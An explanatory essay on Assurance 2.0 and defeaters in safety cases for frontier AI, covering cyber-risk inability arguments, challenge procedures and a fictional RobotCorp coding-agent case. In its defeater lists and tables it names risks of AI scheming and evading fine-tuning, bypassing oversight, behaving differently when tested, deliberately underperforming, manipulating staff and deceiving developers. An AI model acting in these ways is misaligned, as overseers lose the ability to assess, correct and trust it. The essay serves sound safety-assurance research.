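# Whether indefeasible justification is attainable for safety claims about frontier AI systems

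## What does it mean for a safety claim to be indefeasibly justified?

A safety claim is a statement that a system will not cause unacceptable harm when people use it for a stated purpose in a stated setting. Makers of aircraft and nuclear plants have defended such claims for decades, and developers of frontier AI systems now make them too. A frontier AI system is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models, together with the tools and safeguards it runs with. Before release, its developer might have to defend a claim such as "Deploying this model does not pose unacceptable cyber risk."

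A safety claim is indefeasibly justified when its justification is so thorough that no credible doubt remains that would change the decision. Robin Bloomfield, of City, University of London and the safety consultancy Adelard, and John Rushby, of the research institute SRI International, proposed this unusually strict standard in *Assurance 2.0: A Manifesto* (2020) and later settled on the definition given here. Test results help, but someone making the claim must also explain why those particular tests are enough. Most of Bloomfield and Rushby's examples come from conventional engineering, though the manifesto lists machine learning among the challenges that prompted it. Their *Assurance 2.0* web page lists a recent application to AI, in which a team from the UK organisation Arcadia Impact used the method to review Google DeepMind's 2024 investigation of dangerous capabilities in language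 models.

### The parts of a safety case

*The Indefeasibility Criterion for Assurance Cases* (Rushby, 2020) uses the UK Ministry of Defence's definition of a safety case as a structured argument, supported by a body of evidence, that a system is safe "for a given application in a given operating environment". The last phrase matters for AI because a case for a model that vetted staff use inside one company does not carry over to a public release of the same model.

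*Confidence in Assurance 2.0 Cases* (Bloomfield and Rushby, 2024) divides a case into claims, argument and evidence. A claim is a statement about the system or its surroundings that may be true or false, and the top-level claim is the one the whole case is meant to establish (here, the sentence about cyber risk). Evidence consists of observations, measurements and experiments. The argument is the set of steps from the evidence to the top-level claim, and each step includes a written explanation of why its claim follows from the claims or evidence below it.

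Suppose the developer argues by listing routes to harm. The subclaims are that the model gives an unskilled person no significant help in writing working malware, gives experts no significant help in finding unknown flaws in software, and cannot carry out an intrusion on its own. All of these could be true and the top-level claim still false, because the model might do damage by a route that nobody listed, such as writing messages that trick employees into giving up their passwords. So the developer must also claim that the listed routes are the only ones that matter. Bloomfield and Rushby call this a *side-claim*, a condition that must hold for the inference to be deductively valid. A typical side-claim in conventional engineering is that the analysts have identified all the hazards.

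*Assurance 2.0 in a Nutshell* (Bloomfield and Rushby, 2024) brings evidence into the argument in two stages, first as a claim about what the evidence is and then as a claim about what it means. For example, "The model solved 4 of 50 hacking exercises" is a claim about a measurement, which anyone with the logs could check. The developer wants the more useful claim that "The model cannot carry out an intrusion on its own", but inferring it from the measurement needs its own defence.

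### The stopped clock and the idea of a defeater

Someone can have a reason for a true belief and still be badly placed to assert it. Rushby illustrates this with an example from the philosopher Bertrand Russell. Alice looks at a clock that reads two o'clock and correctly concludes that it is two o'clock, but she does not know that the clock stopped exactly twelve hours earlier.

Alice's belief is true, and looking at a clock is normally a good reason for a belief about the time. Knowledge had been treated as justified true belief since Plato, but cases like this one persuaded most philosophers that something was missing, particularly after Edmund Gettier published two examples of his own in 1963. In such cases, good luck cancels out bad luck. Here the clock has stopped, but Alice happens to look at it when it shows the right time. Rushby takes an engineer's view that the justification was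 weak because nobody had considered whether the clock was working.

The same thing can happen in a test laboratory. Suppose a developer runs fifty hacking exercises and the model fails them all, but a configuration error had cut off its tools, so it would have failed whatever its ability. If the model really is poor at hacking, the developer's claim is true, but the developer is no more entitled to it than Alice is to hers. If the next model is good at hacking, the same error could hide that. Assessors cannot check a claim directly against the truth, but they can inspect and improve its justification. As Rushby puts it, full knowledge would require omniscience, and well-justified belief is the best that people can achieve.

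"The clock has stopped" is a *defeater*, a statement that would remove Alice's justification for thinking it is two o'clock if she believed it. A defeater can challenge a claim, an inference or a piece of evidence. Bloomfield, Netkachova and Rushby (2024), in *Defeaters and Eliminative Argumentation In Assurance 2.0*, compare a defeater's place in an argument to a hazard's place in a system, so they want engineers to search for defeaters as methodically as they do for hazards.

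Some defeaters, usually called *rebutting* defeaters, contradict a claim outright. A report that someone has used the model to break into a well-defended network would be one. Others, which the manifesto calls *undercutting* defeaters, remove the support for a claim without showing that it is false. If the scoring program turned out to have recorded successful intrusions as failures, for example, the developer would not know whether the model is dangerous. Rushby's chapter divides this second kind further, using "undercutting" for doubts about whether a claim follows from its support and "undermining" for doubts about the support itself, but the broad division is enough for most purposes.

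Defeaters that remove support are easy to miss because the data can be accurate. Bloomfield and Rushby retell a case from the Second World War, when the US Army Air Force asked a group of statisticians where to add armour to its planes. Inspectors had examined planes that returned and counted 1.73 bullet holes per square foot in the fuselage and 1.11 in the engines. This seemed to favour armouring the fuselage, but the figures showed where a plane could take damage and survive. The statistician Abraham Wald therefore advised armouring the areas with fewer holes.

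A defeater may also turn out to be false. In an example Rushby takes from the philosophical literature, a witness sees Tom Grabit steal a library book, but Tom's mother insists that he is away on a trip and has an identical twin. Her claim would defeat the witness's justification if it were true, but she has dementia, there is no twin, and Tom stole the book. An assessor therefore has to investigate an objection before knowing whether it defeats the justification.

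### Three readings of "indefeasible"

The simplest definition is that a justified belief is indefeasible if it has no undefeated defeaters. Read literally, this means that no fact would overturn the justification if it came to light. A second, weaker reading requires only that nobody can imagine a defeater. A third requires that assessors have identified and examined every credible doubt and knowingly decided what to do about it. Bloomfield and Rushby have moved between these readings over the years.

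| Date | Source | Wording of the standard |
|---|---|---|
| April and June 2020 | Bloomfield and Rushby, manifesto, versions 1 and 2 | No new information would change the evaluation or, "more realistically", the assessors cannot imagine any |
| July 2020 | Rushby, chapter | The same pair of conditions, applied to withdrawing belief in the case |
| January 2021 | Bloomfield and Rushby, manifesto, version 3 | No credible doubts remain; assessors know of the residual doubts, have examined them and have consciously decided on them |
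| May 2024 | Bloomfield and colleagues, report on defeaters | No overlooked or unresolved doubts could change the judgement |
| September 2024 | Bloomfield and Rushby, paper on confidence | Assessors have considered and countered all credible doubts and are confident that none remain that could change the decision |
| October 2024 | Bloomfield and Rushby, two-page summary | "No credible new information would change the judgement" |

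The 2020 texts state the first reading, then give the weaker second reading in the same sentence. The change to credible doubts came between June 2020 and January 2021, and the later documents essentially keep it.

A claim might satisfy the first reading, but no fallible assessor could show that it does. They would have to know that every undiscovered fact is harmless, and anyone who knew that would not need a safety case. Rushby notes that the philosopher Charles Peirce defined truth in a similar way, as what would survive inquiry however far anyone pursued it. The same obstacle applies to flight-control software and to kettles, so if frontier AI systems failed only this version of the standard, we would learn nothing specific about them.

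The second reading is attainable, but it measures the wrong thing. If we apply it loosely, Alice passes just because it never occurs to her that clocks stop. If we apply it strictly, almost nobody passes, because a determined reviewer can always imagine news that would change the verdict, such as a confession that an engineer invented the test logs. Rushby clearly intends neither result. He expects an energetic search for defeaters, and he expects the finished case to let assessors dismiss "nuisance" objections quickly because the record already answers them. Those expectations amount to the third reading.

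The third reading is therefore the one worth testing. People can try to meet it by finding doubts, investigating them and recording a decision. It also allows for error. *Understanding* (2026) maps the philosopher Catherine Elgin's theory of knowledge onto Assurance 2.0, and treats the analysis of defeaters as one of the method's ways of practising fallibilism, the view that any of our beliefs might be wrong. A claim could meet the third reading in March and be overturned in June, when somebody discovers something that no competent assessor had reason to suspect. Bloomfield and colleagues accept that even a case they would call indefeasibly sound may rest on a hazard analysis, and that nobody can declare a hazard analysis perfect. They express the remaining uncertainty as a separate degree of confidence.

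The paper on confidence also ties the standard to a decision, whereas the other 2024 documents refer to a judgement. This difference matters in practice. Learning that the model solves six of the fifty exercises rather than four might change an assessor's estimate of its skill without changing the decision to release it, in which case the news would not defeat the justification under the decision wording.

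Whether a claim meets this standard then depends on which doubts count as "credible". If assessors apply the word narrowly, they can meet the standard easily by dismissing awkward doubts as far-fetched; if they apply it broadly enough, they are back at the first reading. It is credible that a clock has stopped, because clocks do stop, but not that a demon has reset every clock in the city. Rushby partly filters such doubts by asking engineers to scrutinise each proposed defeater for relevance, effectiveness and parsimony, but he and Bloomfield leave the final decision to skilled human judgement. In civil aviation, that judgement draws on a long record of certified designs and investigated accidents. Assessors of a frontier model have a much shorter record, and two competent people may disagree over whether a given doubt is credible.

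### Why the reasoning steps must be deductive

Assessors cannot examine a doubt that the argument hides from them, and this is the main reason for Bloomfield and Rushby's strictest rule. In ordinary practice the steps of a safety argument are often *inductive*: the subclaims strongly suggest the claim above them without guaranteeing it. Assurance 2.0 asks for *deductive* steps, in which the claim has to be true if everything below it is true. With a side-claim W, subclaims S₁ to Sₙ and a parent claim C, the step must have the form

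(W and S₁ and S₂ and … and Sₙ) implies C.

In an inductive step, the premises strongly suggest the conclusion but do not guarantee it, so a defeater can overturn the conclusion even when every premise is true. Rushby gives the example of an aeroplane whose wheels, rudder and wings are each safe. It does not follow that the aeroplane is safe, because safety depends on how the parts work together. By contrast, if three parts run in sequence with limits of 3, 4 and 2 milliseconds, it does follow that the system responds within a required 10 milliseconds, provided that whatever connects the parts adds no more than 1 millisecond. That condition is the side-claim, and writing it down lets a reviewer see exactly what to check.

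The rule applies to reasoning, not to the use of evidence. No set of test results logically proves that software is correct or that a model lacks a skill. Bloomfield and Rushby therefore let assessors accept a claim when the weight of evidence for it passes a threshold. The argument built on those claims should then proceed like a proof. Its conclusion is only as reliable as its premises, which are plausible but never certain. The rule moves the uncertainty to places where someone has to defend a judgement about it.

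Some researchers hold that safety arguments cannot be deductive because the systems are too complex and too uncertain. Rushby answers that managing complexity and uncertainty is the whole purpose of a safety case. He takes more trouble over an objection from the philosophy of science, which he traces to Carl Hempel. A metal bar lengthens in proportion to the rise in its temperature, unless something rigid encases it, or someone is hammering one end flat, and so on without limit. If even a law of physics needs an endless list of exceptions, a finite list of side-claims looks like wishful thinking. Rushby concedes that, in the abstract, nobody can be sure of having listed every assumption. He would still have engineers claim that the listed assumptions suffice, supply evidence for it and tell reviewers that "this is where we make our stand". (He also argues that they can do this in practice.)

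The concession limits what the rule can do. A deductive step with a false side-claim is as unsafe as an inductive step with the same gap. A developer who writes "these are the only routes to cyber harm" learns nothing new about cyber harm, and may make the case look more complete than it is. The rule helps with review, because it gives critics a specific claim to challenge and requires the developer to support it with evidence. Early in a project, the rule lets engineers attach a dummy side-claim such as "something missing here" as a reminder that the step is incomplete. Where no deductive step seems available, they are asked to flag the gap and give it special attention.

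### Graduated and noetic defeat

The right response to a known doubt depends on how it threatens the evidence. Rushby argues that arguments from tests are not all permanently open to defeat, even though tests only sample what a system can do, because there are two kinds of defeat. *Graduated* defeat is a weakness that more of the same evidence reduces. Five hundred hacking exercises leave less untried than fifty, and the developer can choose how many to run, just as a software firm can choose how many hours to spend on human review. *Noetic* defeat is a flaw that removes the whole basis of the evidence. His examples are a faulty way of judging whether a test succeeded, and tests of components that differ from those in the finished system.

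If the scoring program records successful intrusions as failures, five hundred exercises provide no more evidence of a model's skill than fifty. The manifesto's test is whether the evidence can discriminate between the claim and its opposite, and these scores can't, because a skilled model and an unskilled one would both be recorded as failing. The manifesto also gives a subtler example, in which engineers had checked their method of judging tests against the previous version of a system. The requirements had changed slightly since then, and the earlier check provided no evidence that the method worked for the ones that changed.

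Rushby's rule is to eliminate noetic defeaters and manage graduated ones. A developer who responds to a noetic doubt by running more tests spends money and learns nothing, and outsiders may mistake the extra results for stronger support. The two kinds of defeater are sometimes hard to tell apart. Suppose none of the fifty exercises requires the model to work for longer than an hour. More one-hour exercises will not reveal what it can do in a week, but week-long ones might, so whether the weakness is graduated depends on whether the developer counts week-long exercises as more of the same kind of test.

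### What becomes of a defeater

In the software that supports Assurance 2.0, reviewers attach a concern to the part of the argument it affects. Bloomfield and colleagues call the concern a doubt until someone investigates it. Until then, the software marks the affected claim as unsupported, along with every claim that depends on it, up to the top-level claim. The case stays open until the assessors have dealt with the concern in one of three ways.

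They may *refute* the defeater by showing that it is false. The original argument then stands, and the record of the exchange stays in the file for anyone who later raises the same objection. Or they may *sustain* the defeater by showing that it is true, and the developers must then change the argument and possibly the system.

Bloomfield and colleagues illustrate both outcomes with an electrician who has installed a new light. The case that the light is OK rests on the bulb, the switch and the wiring, with a side-claim that nothing else needs checking. A reviewer objects that the light might work today and fail next week. The electrician can refute one part of the objection, that the bulb may soon wear out, by showing that it is a long-lasting LED. But the wider objection still stands, because "OK" should have included the near future. The electrician has to restate the claim with a period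 of time and a pattern of use, and argue for it again.

The remaining option is to accept the defeater as a *residual doubt*, one that assessors have identified, examined and knowingly accepted as too small to change the decision. For instance, engineers may have designed a system to survive the failure of one sensor because historical evidence indicates that this is enough, while knowing that two could fail together. Before assessors accept such a doubt, Bloomfield and Rushby require them to consider how likely they are to be wrong in setting it aside and what the worst result would be if they were, and to show that the combined risk falls below a threshold of concern. A doubt above the threshold counts as significant, and the developers must eliminate or mitigate it. Minor doubts can add up, so assessors must also keep count of them ("10 might be OK, but not 100"). At the final assessment,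 the only doubts that may remain are negligible ones and minor ones whose number and combined severity stay below the threshold.

Once assessors accept a residual doubt, the software treats it as false when checking the logic of the finished case, so the doubt no longer weakens anything above it. If the assessors misjudged the doubt, the structure of the argument will not reveal the mistake. The worst-case requirement is therefore the hard part of the test for the claim about cyber risk. If the worst result is an intrusion that shuts down a hospital network, assessors can call a doubt residual only if they can defend a very low probability that they have misjudged it.

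## How do safety cases for frontier AI use defeaters?

Two papers brought safety cases to frontier AI in 2024. Clymer and colleagues pointed to six British industries that already used them, and Buhl and colleagues pointed to nuclear power, aviation and autonomous vehicles. Clymer and colleagues describe a safety case as an organised set of reasons for thinking that a system will probably not do serious harm in a particular setting. Buhl and colleagues describe it as a structured argument that a system is "safe enough to deploy in a given way". Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026) quote both definitions in *Clear, Compelling Arguments*.

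Neither definition requires developers to answer every credible doubt. Barrett, Fox and colleagues (2025) introduced that stricter requirement in *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases*, where they applied Assurance 2.0 to a template that Goemans and colleagues wrote in 2024.

### The template for cyber risk

Goemans and colleagues at the UK's AI Security Institute wrote a template for an *inability argument*, an argument that a model is safe because it lacks the capability to cause the harm in question. A *control argument* is instead that safeguards would contain a capable model, and a *trustworthiness argument* is that a capable model would not use its capability to do harm. The template's top-level claim, C1.1, is "Deploying the AI system does not pose unacceptable cyber risk". It rests on the subclaims that the model would not help attackers carry out conventional cyberattacks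 in any realistic setting, even without safeguards (C2.1), and that it poses no risk of novel cyberattacks (C2.2).

Tests can support the first subclaim. For instance, one claim in the template is that the model scored no higher than a "Cybersecurity Apprentice" on a set of software vulnerability tasks. Tests are of little use for C2.2, because nobody can write an exercise for a kind of attack nobody yet understands. Goemans and colleagues proposed watching for novel attacks after release instead.

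They also named eight defeaters, five of which concern the tests. Evaluators may slant the tasks under pressure, combined scores may hide real capabilities, attackers' own datasets may undermine the evaluation, developers may not see how others enhance the model, and a model may scheme and evade fine-tuning. The other three concern what happens after release. Cyber risks may outpace monitoring, victims may not disclose serious attacks, and developers have reasons to avoid shutting a model down.

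Goemans and colleagues hint at how to mitigate many of these doubts but leave doing so to whoever fills in the template. They search for defeaters but don't require, as Bloomfield and Rushby do, that no credible one survive. The omission matters because when Barrett and colleagues used a language model to simulate a panel of experts, the panel rated seven of the eight defeaters as more likely true than false.

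### Filling in the argument

Barrett and colleagues say they aim for an indefeasible justification for deployment, and they follow the three stages of Assurance 2.0. Developers build a positive case, challengers search it for defeaters, and assessors then decide whether any remaining doubts are small enough to accept.

Barrett and colleagues wrote a hypothetical argument beneath C2.2 so that they had something to challenge. One claim in it is that the developer can detect a new type of attack and take the model offline within seven days. Monitoring takes up to one day to detect the attack, staff take up to five to revise the safety case, and the developer takes up to one more to withdraw the model. These limits add up to seven days only if each activity begins as soon as the previous one ends, so Barrett and colleagues added that condition as a side-claim. Another claim is that a novel attack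 made possible by AI would do no more than $1 billion of damage in seven days. It is supported by the claim that no earlier novel attack has cost more than that in the seven days after its detection, and a further side-claim is meant to justify reasoning from past attacks to future ones.

The argument no longer depends on what the model is unable to do. All these claims could be true of a model that was very good at inventing attacks, provided that the developer noticed quickly and the damage stayed below the limit. The subclaims would also remain true after an attack that cost $900 million, but few people would then agree that the model posed "no risk" of novel attacks. Barrett and colleagues do not claim that the argument is strong, and they point out that someone could object that it counts only monetary harm.

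### Challengers and their checklist

People who write a safety case for their own product want the case to succeed. Barrett and colleagues expect this to distort the writers' reasoning, for example by leading them to test a model's hacking skill on tasks that are unlikely to reveal it. Barrett and colleagues propose letting the writers argue as strongly as they can for safety and recruiting other people to argue against it. They compare this to a trial, in which the defence and the prosecution are both partial but the exchange between them usually leads to an accurate verdict.

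The safety case goes through three rounds of challenge, and the team revises it after each one. The team first criticises its own case, using language models, checklists and "pre-mortems", in which members suppose that the case has failed and ask why. Experts from elsewhere in the organisation then look for what the team missed. Finally, outsiders such as testing organisations, government agencies and independent researchers challenge the case.

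Some practical evidence supports using outsiders. External reviewers found that a missile defence system was vulnerable to inadvertent launch. Someone involved said they found the problem partly because they had no strong bias towards confirming that the system was safe.

The team that wrote the safety case also decides how to revise it, whereas a trial has a separate judge. Barrett and colleagues write at one point that defeaters the team cannot readily address become residual doubts. Under Bloomfield and Rushby's stricter rule, such a doubt must also be too small to change the decision.

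The checklist has nineteen entries in four groups, covering faulty reasoning, uncertainty about the future, gaps in completeness and cognitive biases. The example of circular reasoning is a test cited as evidence that a model lacks an ability, when its designers had assumed that AI systems lack that ability. In the equivocation example, a team notices that "uplift" has a stricter meaning near the top of the argument than in the claims below. In the confirmation bias example, a team realises that it has chosen an unusually difficult task to test for a capability and replaces it with an easier one.

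These entries are prompts for finding defeaters, and a team can answer some of them without removing any doubt. For "unknown unknowns", the question is whether the team has acknowledged that some risks are inherently unpredictable, and the suggested response is to describe the limits of the evidence and plan for monitoring. Doing so records the doubt, but the team still has to show that the doubt could not change the decision.

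### Following one doubt

In one example from the checklist, a challenger points out how little evidence there is about novel cyberattacks. Barrett and colleagues most closely examine defeater D1, a more specific objection of the same kind from their diagram of the argument. The objection is that attackers have launched new types of attack in the past that went undetected for many weeks.

D1 challenges the evidence that monitoring will detect every novel attack within a day. Until someone resolves D1, that claim and every claim that rests on it, including C1.1, count as unsupported.

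According to Barrett and colleagues, if the investigation refuted D1, assessors would weigh the evidence for monitoring in the usual way. They might give it more weight if it came from two sources, such as criminal chat groups and reports shared between companies' security teams, and each source revealed attacks that the other missed. But Barrett and colleagues think an investigation would quite likely sustain D1, because some attackers exploit flaws for long periods without detection and all of them have reason to hide. The developer might respond by reducing the model's ability to devise novel attacks and collecting new evidence. If the doubt were still significant after that, the case would fail.

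To show how the rest of the method works, Barrett and colleagues assume a milder outcome, in which monitoring finds every novel attack but sometimes finds it late. They treat the delay as a minor residual doubt, ignore it when weighing the evidence, and assess its risk separately. That assessment requires estimating how often a novel attack will escape detection for more than a day and how much harm it will do. Nobody can do this convincingly for a kind of attack that nobody has seen. Goemans and colleagues had turned to monitoring because they could not test for such attacks, but the doubt about monitoring raises the same problem. Barrett and colleagues recognise the difficulty and expect it to recur with other harms from frontier AI. They suggest putting more emphasis on resilience but do not develop the idea.

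D1 therefore remains unresolved, and the assumption that late detection is minor is generous. The historical figures cover only the seven days after detection, so if an attack runs for three weeks before anyone notices it, nothing in the argument limits the damage done in that time.

### Which doubt to tackle first

The order in which a team deals with defeaters can affect how soon it learns that a safety case is failing, which is most urgent when the model is already in use. The order cannot turn a failing case into a passing one, because Assurance 2.0 requires the team to deal with every defeater.

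Barrett and colleagues would have teams begin with defeaters that threaten the logic of the argument. Next come those that would force the largest changes to the argument or the system, because such changes can make earlier work useless. The team ranks the rest with a formula:

score = (w₁ × probability + w₂ × impact) ÷ (w₃ × effort)

Probability is the chance that an investigation will sustain the defeater. Impact is how much confidence in the top-level claim would rise if the team refuted the defeater. All three quantities run from 0 to 1, and the team chooses the weights (w₁, w₂ and w₃) in advance.

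Barrett and colleagues use the formula to compare D1 with D2, the objection that executives under pressure to keep a model online may not follow the shutdown protocol. They set every weight to 1 and use invented values. D1 has a probability of 0.75, an impact of 0.08 and an effort of 0.6, which gives a score of 1.38. The figures for D2 are 0.65, 0.03 and 0.8, which give a score of 0.85. The team should therefore investigate D1, late detection, first.

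With equal weights, impact hardly affects the result, because its values are about a tenth the size of the probabilities. Barrett and colleagues notice this and recommend testing how sensitive the ranking is to the weights. Dividing by effort can also give a high rank to a doubt that is probably false and barely matters. A doubt with a probability of 0.2, an impact of 0.01 and an effort of 0.1 would score 2.1, ahead of both D1 and D2. This does no harm if the team investigates every doubt before release, but otherwise the doubts left over are likely to be the ones that take the most work.

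### Seventeen open doubts about a coding agent

By 2026 some of the same researchers were less hopeful about inability arguments. In *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions*, Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues (2026) write that such arguments will probably not remain viable for the most capable systems. They cite the stealth and situational awareness that OpenAI's agents showed in an incident that year involving the AI company Hugging Face.

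The main example is RobotCorp, a fictional company whose robots work alongside people in places such as car factories. Its chief executive wants to use a coding agent built on Google's Gemini 2.5 to write software for the robots. Four researchers acted as the company's safety experts and decision-makers in a twelve-week trial, mainly to test a proposal for assessing whether decision-makers understand the systems they approve. They first tried to reuse Google DeepMind's argument that the model cannot scheme well enough to cause severe harm, but found defeaters they could not mitigate.

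The team responded by restricting the agent to product development and adding safeguards. It also changed the decision from whether to deploy the agent to whether to fund more work on those safeguards and gather evidence about them. Barrett and colleagues count this as a success for the method because the team had learned from the defeaters which parts of the plan to change.

The new top-level claim is that the agent has less than a 1 in 10,000 chance of causing unacceptable harm over three months. The company defines unacceptable harm as any death, more than one casualty, or a loss above $10 million. The case relies mainly on safeguards around the model. Some limit what the robots can physically do, regardless of their software, and others are intended to stop harmful code from reaching the product or to remove it afterwards. The old inability argument remains as extra support, though the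 team expects to delete it.

The team listed eighteen defeaters and rated their severity. New safeguards have made one of them obsolete. The other seventeen remain unresolved:

| Part of the case | Unresolved doubt | Severity |
|---|---|---|
| Safeguards | The agent may act faster than its overseers can respond | High |
| Safeguards | The safeguards may share a way of failing, although the case assumes that they do not | High |
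| Safeguards | One check on the code has no precedent, so there is no past practice to judge it by | Moderate |
| Inability | Harm may arise without stealth | Moderate |
| Inability | "Basic situational awareness" is too vague to confirm or refute | Moderate |
| Inability | The agent may use strategies that no human would, so a comparison with human skill may understate the risk | Structural for this branch |
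| Inability | The agent may have non-human abilities that let it bypass oversight | Moderate |
| Inability | The agent may succeed by trying many options without understanding its situation | Moderate |
| Inability | The stealth tests are unrealistic and do not isolate stealth from other skills | Moderate |
| Inability | The awareness tests are narrow and have no protection against deliberate underperformance | Moderate |
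| Inability | A model that recognises a test may change its behaviour | High for this branch |
| Inability | The claims about stealth and awareness depend on the same test method | High |
| Inability | The human scores are noisy, and the comparison reverses on two of five tasks | Moderate |
| Inability | Tools, memory and accumulated context may add abilities that the tested model lacked | High |
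| Whole case | Nobody has derived the 1 in 10,000 target or assessed confidence in it | Moderate |
| Whole case | Continued use of the agent may change employees' behaviour in unforeseeable ways | High |
| Whole case | Staff who are barred from using the agent may use it undetected | Moderate |

Barrett and colleagues give two reasons why these open defeaters need not make the case fail. First, an unresolved defeater shows where the team needs more evidence or a better argument, and does not by itself indicate that the case will fail. Second, many of these doubts would defeat an inability argument on its own, but they matter less when other safeguards would still work if the agent turned out to be more capable than expected.

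The first reason is sound for a funding decision, because nobody is yet asserting that the agent is safe, and a company can reasonably pay for research into questions it has not answered. Under Assurance 2.0, the same list would leave the top-level claim unsupported and rule out deployment.

The second reason depends on the safeguards, and most of the evidence for them is still "to be gathered". One high-severity doubt is that the safeguards might fail together, which would make having several much less helpful. Deleting the inability argument would remove eleven entries from the table, but some would return in another form. For example, an agent with unexpected ways of bypassing oversight is a problem for any case that relies on oversight.

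The entry about employees is the hardest to reconcile with indefeasibility. Barrett and colleagues rate its severity as high and say that more evidence or better arguments cannot resolve it. RobotCorp could not accept such a severe doubt as residual, so it would have to change the system or the claim until the doubt became minor. Barrett and colleagues include indefeasibility in their definition of a coherent case, but they consider this safety case too immature for an analysis of residual doubt.

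The table is also incomplete. After brainstorming defeaters, the team compared the case with guidance from the UK's National Protective Security Authority on employees who harm their own organisations. The team found routes to harm that were missing from the case, such as an agent that manipulates staff or helps an outsider gain access to company systems. It said many of the surprises deserved further investigation, but it had no time to investigate them.

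### What a card would record

RobotCorp's table gives each doubt's category, target, status and severity, but not who raised it, what prompted them or when the company should look at it again. In *Defeater Cards*, Gohar, Hunter and colleagues (2026) propose a standard form that would record this information. They reviewed 46 papers, drew up sixteen criteria for good records and organized the form around six questions.

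Here is how someone might fill in a card for D1, the doubt about late detection:

| Question | Information on the card | Possible entry for D1 |
|---|---|---|
| What? | The affected claim or evidence, a description and the source of the doubt | Evidence that monitoring detects every novel attack within a day; records of attacks that ran for weeks |
| Why? | Rationale, underlying assumptions and severity | Late detection breaks the seven-day limit; assumes that AI-enabled attacks are no easier to spot than earlier ones |
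| Who? | The reviewers' expertise and any automated tools they used | Cybersecurity specialists from outside the developer |
| When? | Trigger, frequency and stage of the system's life | After release; reopen if someone discloses another attack that went unnoticed for more than a day |
| Where? | The component and the operating conditions | The monitoring service, on networks whose owners do not share reports |
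| How? | Monitoring, mitigation, its reliability and limits, and the remaining risk | Add more sources of reports; attacks that no source reports remain a risk |

The card also has an identifier, version number, date and status (such as open, mitigated or residual), with space for disagreements and other comments. The "when" entry matters especially for frontier AI, because a developer may refute a doubt about one model and forget to reopen it for the next.

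Gohar and colleagues demonstrate the card on a drone and a molecular device, and leave user studies to future work. In the drone example, engineers had assumed that combining several sensors would detect nearby aircraft more reliably. Filling in the card revealed that badly calibrated sensors could amplify one another's errors. The card also recorded that the proposed fix was not available on every airframe.

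Gohar and colleagues adopt the practice of managing defeaters but set no limit on how many may remain. They accept that people cannot mitigate every defeater, and they warn of "defeater hacking", in which a team omits or misclassifies inconvenient defeaters, or adds trivial ones, to make a safety case look robust.

Reviewers assessing a new case also have few published examples of doubts that experts have found credible in the past, even for conventional systems. *A Taxonomy of Real-World Defeaters in Safety Assurance Cases* (Gohar, Hunter and colleagues, 2025) reports just six safety arguments with defeaters, drawn from a search of twenty years of literature and the team's own work on drones.

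### The case for starting earlier

All these methods involve finding flaws in an existing argument. Feakins and colleagues, who work on safety assurance at the University of York, object that in frontier AI, work on the argument usually starts too late. In aviation or nuclear power, engineers identify hazards at the start of a project, change the design to remove or reduce them, and keep the safety case up to date until the system goes out of service. Frontier AI researchers have mostly asked whether a finished model is safe to release. Feakins and colleagues compare this to calling an aircraft safe because it did not crash during tests, when its safety comes from engineering decisions made throughout its development.

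They add that the case for borrowing the method depends on its record in those industries. That record gives AI researchers no reason to expect similar results if they leave out the work that produced it. They risk what safety engineers call "paper safety", a document that confirms a decision somebody has already made.

In an example from the cyber template, they criticize Goemans and colleagues for supporting C2.2, the claim about novel attacks, directly with evidence without explaining why that evidence is sufficient. The criticism is fair because the claim needs so much explanation. Barrett and colleagues had filled in some of the missing steps about a year earlier, which exposed the doubts about detection and shutdown.

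The researchers whom Feakins and colleagues criticize had anticipated part of the wider objection. Clymer and colleagues wrote that their framework could be adapted to decisions about whether to continue training a model, and Buhl and colleagues briefly discussed safety work throughout a system's life. Feakins and colleagues acknowledge both passages but find them too limited. They argue that training and deployment should be assessed together because decisions about one affect the other.

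Their own example covers two dangers: a model that deceives its developers about its aims, and one that helps people make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. For each, they set out controls during development, at deployment and afterwards. Their standard is the British principle of reducing risk to "as low as reasonably practicable", after which a named person decides whether to accept the remaining risk. Their method includes neither indefeasibility nor a formal search for defeaters.

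The critique still matters to anyone who wants an indefeasible case. Reviewers attach doubts to statements in the argument, so if it contains nothing about the training data, they may never ask whether removing some of that data would have made the model safer. RobotCorp's team partly answers the objection by listing routes to harm and redesigning the system around them. But the company buys a finished model and can't control its training. Barrett and colleagues therefore want developers to give customers a safety case for the model itself, including the conditions under which its claims hold and the ways it can fail.

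## Can a claim be secure when nobody fully understands the model?

To make the safety case that RobotCorp would like, its supplier has to explain why the model behaves as claimed. Engineers can do this for an autopilot because they designed it. Nobody designed the internal workings of a frontier model in the same way. Its developer chose the training data and method, and training then set the billions of numbers, called weights, that determine what the model does.

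### The eight steps

Bloomfield and Rushby (2024), in *Where AI Assurance Might Go Wrong*, divide the engineering of a critical system into eight steps:

| Step | What engineers do | Example for an aircraft |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Environment | Describe the world in which the system will work | Weather, aerodynamics, and sensors with their failure rates |
| 2. System requirements | State what effect the system should have on that world | Hold the aircraft's altitude within a set range |
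| 3. Hazard analysis | Look for circumstances that could lead to harm | The nose pitches down without a command |
| 4. Safety requirements | Limit what the system may do and how often it may fail | No single fault may lead to a catastrophic failure |
| 5. Requirements validation | Check that the safety requirements deal with every hazard | A new fire suppression system could itself fail, so engineers repeat the analysis |
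| 6. System specification | Describe how the system is to work | Rules for turning sensor readings into control movements |
| 7. Implementation and verification | Build the system and show that it satisfies the safety requirements | Code reviews, tests, and analysis of the code without running it |
| 8. Assurance case | Argue that the other steps were sufficient | The case for putting the aircraft into service |

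According to Bloomfield and Rushby, no modern aircraft has had an accident because verification (step 7) failed, even though engineers use fairly elementary methods and very little formal proof. They attribute the failures that have occurred to step 5, and sometimes to earlier steps. In the Boeing 737 MAX crashes, for example, the makers had not dealt with the hazard of a single faulty sensor.

Learned models make steps 6 and 7 difficult as well. A developer can write down how it wants a model to behave, but step 6 calls for a description of how the system produces that behaviour. In step 7, a reviewer can read an autopilot's code line by line and ask what each line is for, but cannot do the same with a list of weights. (Frontier models also complicate steps 1 to 5, because developers do not know how customers will use them.)

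### Why near-complete understanding?

In their paper on confidence, Bloomfield and Rushby write that justified confidence requires "near-complete understanding" of how a system works, what its hazards are, how its makers dealt with them, and how anyone can be sure they did so correctly. *Assurance of AI Systems From a Dependability Perspective* (Bloomfield and Rushby, 2024) describes such understanding as infeasible for AI and machine learning.

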